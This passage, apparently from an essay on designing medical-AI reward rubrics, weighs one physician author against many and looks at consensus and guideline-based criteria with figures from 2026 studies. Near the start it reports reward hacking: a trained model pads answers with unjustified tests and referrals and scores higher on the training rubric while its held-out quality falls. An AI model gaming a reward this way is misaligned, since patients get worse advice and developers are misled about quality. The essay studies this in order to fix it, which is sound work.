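| Tells him to double his pills without contacting a clinician | −4 | no | no | yes |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.125 |

After GRPO compares the answers within the group, A and B each get +0.71 and C gets −1.41. Training now makes both defensible answers more likely, and the author's preference for admission no longer favors one over the other.

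If the rubric leaves out intensity, however, a model can add tests and referrals without losing points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and seeing how the reward changed. Under the usual method of adding up points, recommending an unjustified high-risk test changed the reward by only +0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did. Naming a specific item without analyzing it added 7.3 points.

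Training raised a small model's score on question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long, and important advice got lost in them. A language model did the scoring, but judge models from two families also preferred the untrained model's answers when given no rubric.

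The remedy was to group related criteria and award a group's points only if the answer met all of them and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The needless test then lowered the score by 5.8 points. The trained model scored 36.8 on the agreed criteria, which is better than 26.0 but still well below its starting score. So a rubric for supply-sensitive care should score reasonable levels of care equally but penalize a test that carries a clear risk and has no purpose.

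How many points each criterion gets is also a matter of style. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note that the usual weighted average is sensitive to how people set the weights, and that a model can make up for poor accuracy with easy gains in completeness. Two doctors who list identical criteria but weight them differently can therefore train different models. Lan and colleagues trained on one type of criterion at a time, such as accuracy, and raised a small model's score from 0.690 to 0.716. This removes the trade-off between types, but the rubric author's weights still matter within each type.

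Someone also has to decide which category a question belongs to, and doctors may disagree about that. A panel's disagreements can help with the decision. The RAND/UCLA method classifies a procedure as uncertain when its experts split, and a developer could similarly withhold points for any treatment on which doctors from different places disagree. Strong evidence should take priority over the vote, because otherwise the defibrillator would earn points again.

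### How recent projects compare

No project from 2026 follows this scheme exactly, but several test parts of it.

Lyu and colleagues matched the drafted criteria to whichever of two answers most of their three physicians preferred. The three split on 45 percent of the questions, so one physician picked at random would have been in the minority on about 15 percent of all questions. This is a rough lower bound on how often a single author would have rewarded a different answer, because each physician's own vote counted toward the majority.

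The minority's opinion disappears from the data before anyone writes a criterion. That does no harm if the minority overlooked something, but if the two answers offered different reasonable treatments, the rubric will contain a preference written as a standard.

The second physician approved 75 percent of the rubrics in the first round and all of them by the third. This review is useful for catching mistakes, but both physicians worked from the same draft. When clinicians independently wrote rubrics for medical notes, the resulting rankings agreed only moderately, so approving a rubric is a much weaker form of agreement than writing the same one.

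The 119 general principles from this work mostly avoid the problem of intensity. One is that an answer about a condition that might be serious should explain this calmly, list next steps in order, and specify when and where to seek care. Another is that the answer should admit what a conversation can't establish without an examination. Doctors with very different practice styles could accept both. Yang and colleagues likewise derived criteria such as staying faithful to the patient's recorded data. Two experts who checked 500 of their groupings agreed 95 percent of the time, though sorting criteria by topic is far easier than deciding what the criteria should require.

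*ConRub-Med* replaced the doctors with three language models. Each wrote 20 to 30 criteria per question, and a fourth model kept only those that all three supported. A small model trained on these criteria scored 32.7 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for models trained on criteria from just one of the three. Two medical experts who didn't know the source of the criteria also rated those from the full process as more relevant.

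This is the most direct evidence that agreement among authors improves a reward, but the gain was small. Averaged over six medical tests, the consensus version scored 49.3, compared with 47.5 to 48.9 for the others. Its score for following instructions fell to 45, while the others stayed above 80, and the researchers recovered most of that loss only after changing how training handled ties. Each comparison used a single training run. If the three models' criteria are as correlated as the judgments in Kohli's study, they are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent authors, and any criterion that all three models omit will also be missing from the consensus version.

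### Criteria from guidelines

Another approach, used in *GAPS* (2025), is to generate criteria from published guidelines. The paper argues that the people who write rubrics for tests like HealthBench give no clear reason for including one point or weighting it above another. This approach suits effective care, where criteria should follow the guidelines.

But guidelines are also written by particular people in particular places. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, built a test from 436 articles in *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. For 82 topics, they compared the US edition with the international one and wrote 731 cases based on conflicts between the two. A developer who trains on the US edition would export American practice, as would one who hires an American cardiologist. A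 smaller project, *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), acknowledges that its criteria rely mainly on British and American guidance, which may not suit other health systems.

Guidance also goes out of date. Bergamaschi and colleagues found enough changes between December 2025 and September 2026 to write 630 cases on 140 recently updated topics. Where there is little evidence, *BMJ Best Practice* relies on expert opinion, so its advice on supply-sensitive care may be one group's practice style published as guidance.

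Doctors borrow heavily from guidelines when they write criteria. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined HealthBench Professional, a test with 1,135 criteria that clinicians established. About 86 percent of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55 to 60 percent of the time in practice. The two percentages measure different things, but they fit the idea that doctors' criteria vary less than their behavior where a standard exists. They also suggest that a developer who pays for an expert's judgment may mostly get what guidelines already provide for free.

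Kaul and Khurshid think this is a loss, and they give a good example. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet and was struggling to take all her pills. The swelling was a side effect of one drug, diltiazem. Another doctor might have raised the dose of her water pill, furosemide, and an AI service that bases its answers on guidelines recommended doing so. Her actual physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified her other medications, and she improved. Guidelines rarely cover a chain of side effects like this one.

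A model that knows a guideline may still fail to apply it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every medical criterion to a dated passage in a source, so the criteria are easy to check and update. Ten models scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on questions about the guidelines, but between 0.18 and 0.45 on cases from real laboratory records. They usually found the relevant patient facts and then failed to connect them to the right evidence. A reward that only credits a model for stating guidelines could leave this weakness in place.

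### The case for a single author

The clearest advantage of a single author is coherence. Suppose three doctors agree that the man with swollen ankles should stay home only if he is stable and has enough help there, but they assess him differently.

| | Is he stable? | Does he have enough help? | Should he stay home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Doctor 3 | no | yes | no |
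| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the developer adopts the majority's view on each point, the rubric will reward answering that he is stable and has enough help but should go to the hospital anyway. None of the three doctors would write that, and any one of them working alone would have produced a consistent rubric.

Expertise is another advantage. A cardiologist who insists on discussing palliative care with Patient B, or a physician who recognizes a drug's side effect where others see a disease, may be outvoted because most colleagues have missed something. But a developer usually can't tell such a doctor from one who is confidently wrong. Asking for the evidence behind each unusual criterion would help, since the author who wants the palliative care conversation can cite a guideline, unlike the author who wants the defibrillator.

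Cost is a weaker reason to rely on one expert than it seems. Lyu and colleagues paid physicians $24 an hour for 632 hours of work, which came to about $15,200, or a little over $2 per question. At $200 an hour, the same work would cost about $126,000, which is a lot for a university group but little for a large AI company. A single doctor would also need about 16 full-time weeks to do it. Using one author saves a lot of money mainly when that author writes general principles, where personal style has the widest effect.

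A compromise is to have one expert lead the writing of the criteria and others check them. In a study by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research, a panel led by a physician reviewed 4,000 questions from users of a personal health assistant and agreed on more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. Scores based on these criteria agreed well with the judgments of six other experts (kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method). In finance and law, *PRBench* (2025) reports that experts agreed 93.9 percent of the time on whether other experts' rubrics were valid. A lead author with good reviewers can evidently produce criteria that other specialists accept.

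Reviewers are better at catching errors than at noticing an author's style, though, because they may approve a valid criterion that they would never have written themselves. To measure style, the developer could have a second doctor from a different region write criteria for some of the same questions without seeing the first set. With the variances used earlier, two authors' styles typically differ by √(2 × 0.08), or 0.4. Over 50 shared questions, the other sources of disagreement would add an error of about √(2 × 0.92 ÷ 50), or 0.19, to the measured difference. Fifty questions would be enough to reveal a typical difference in style, at a small fraction of the cost of writing the whole dataset twice.
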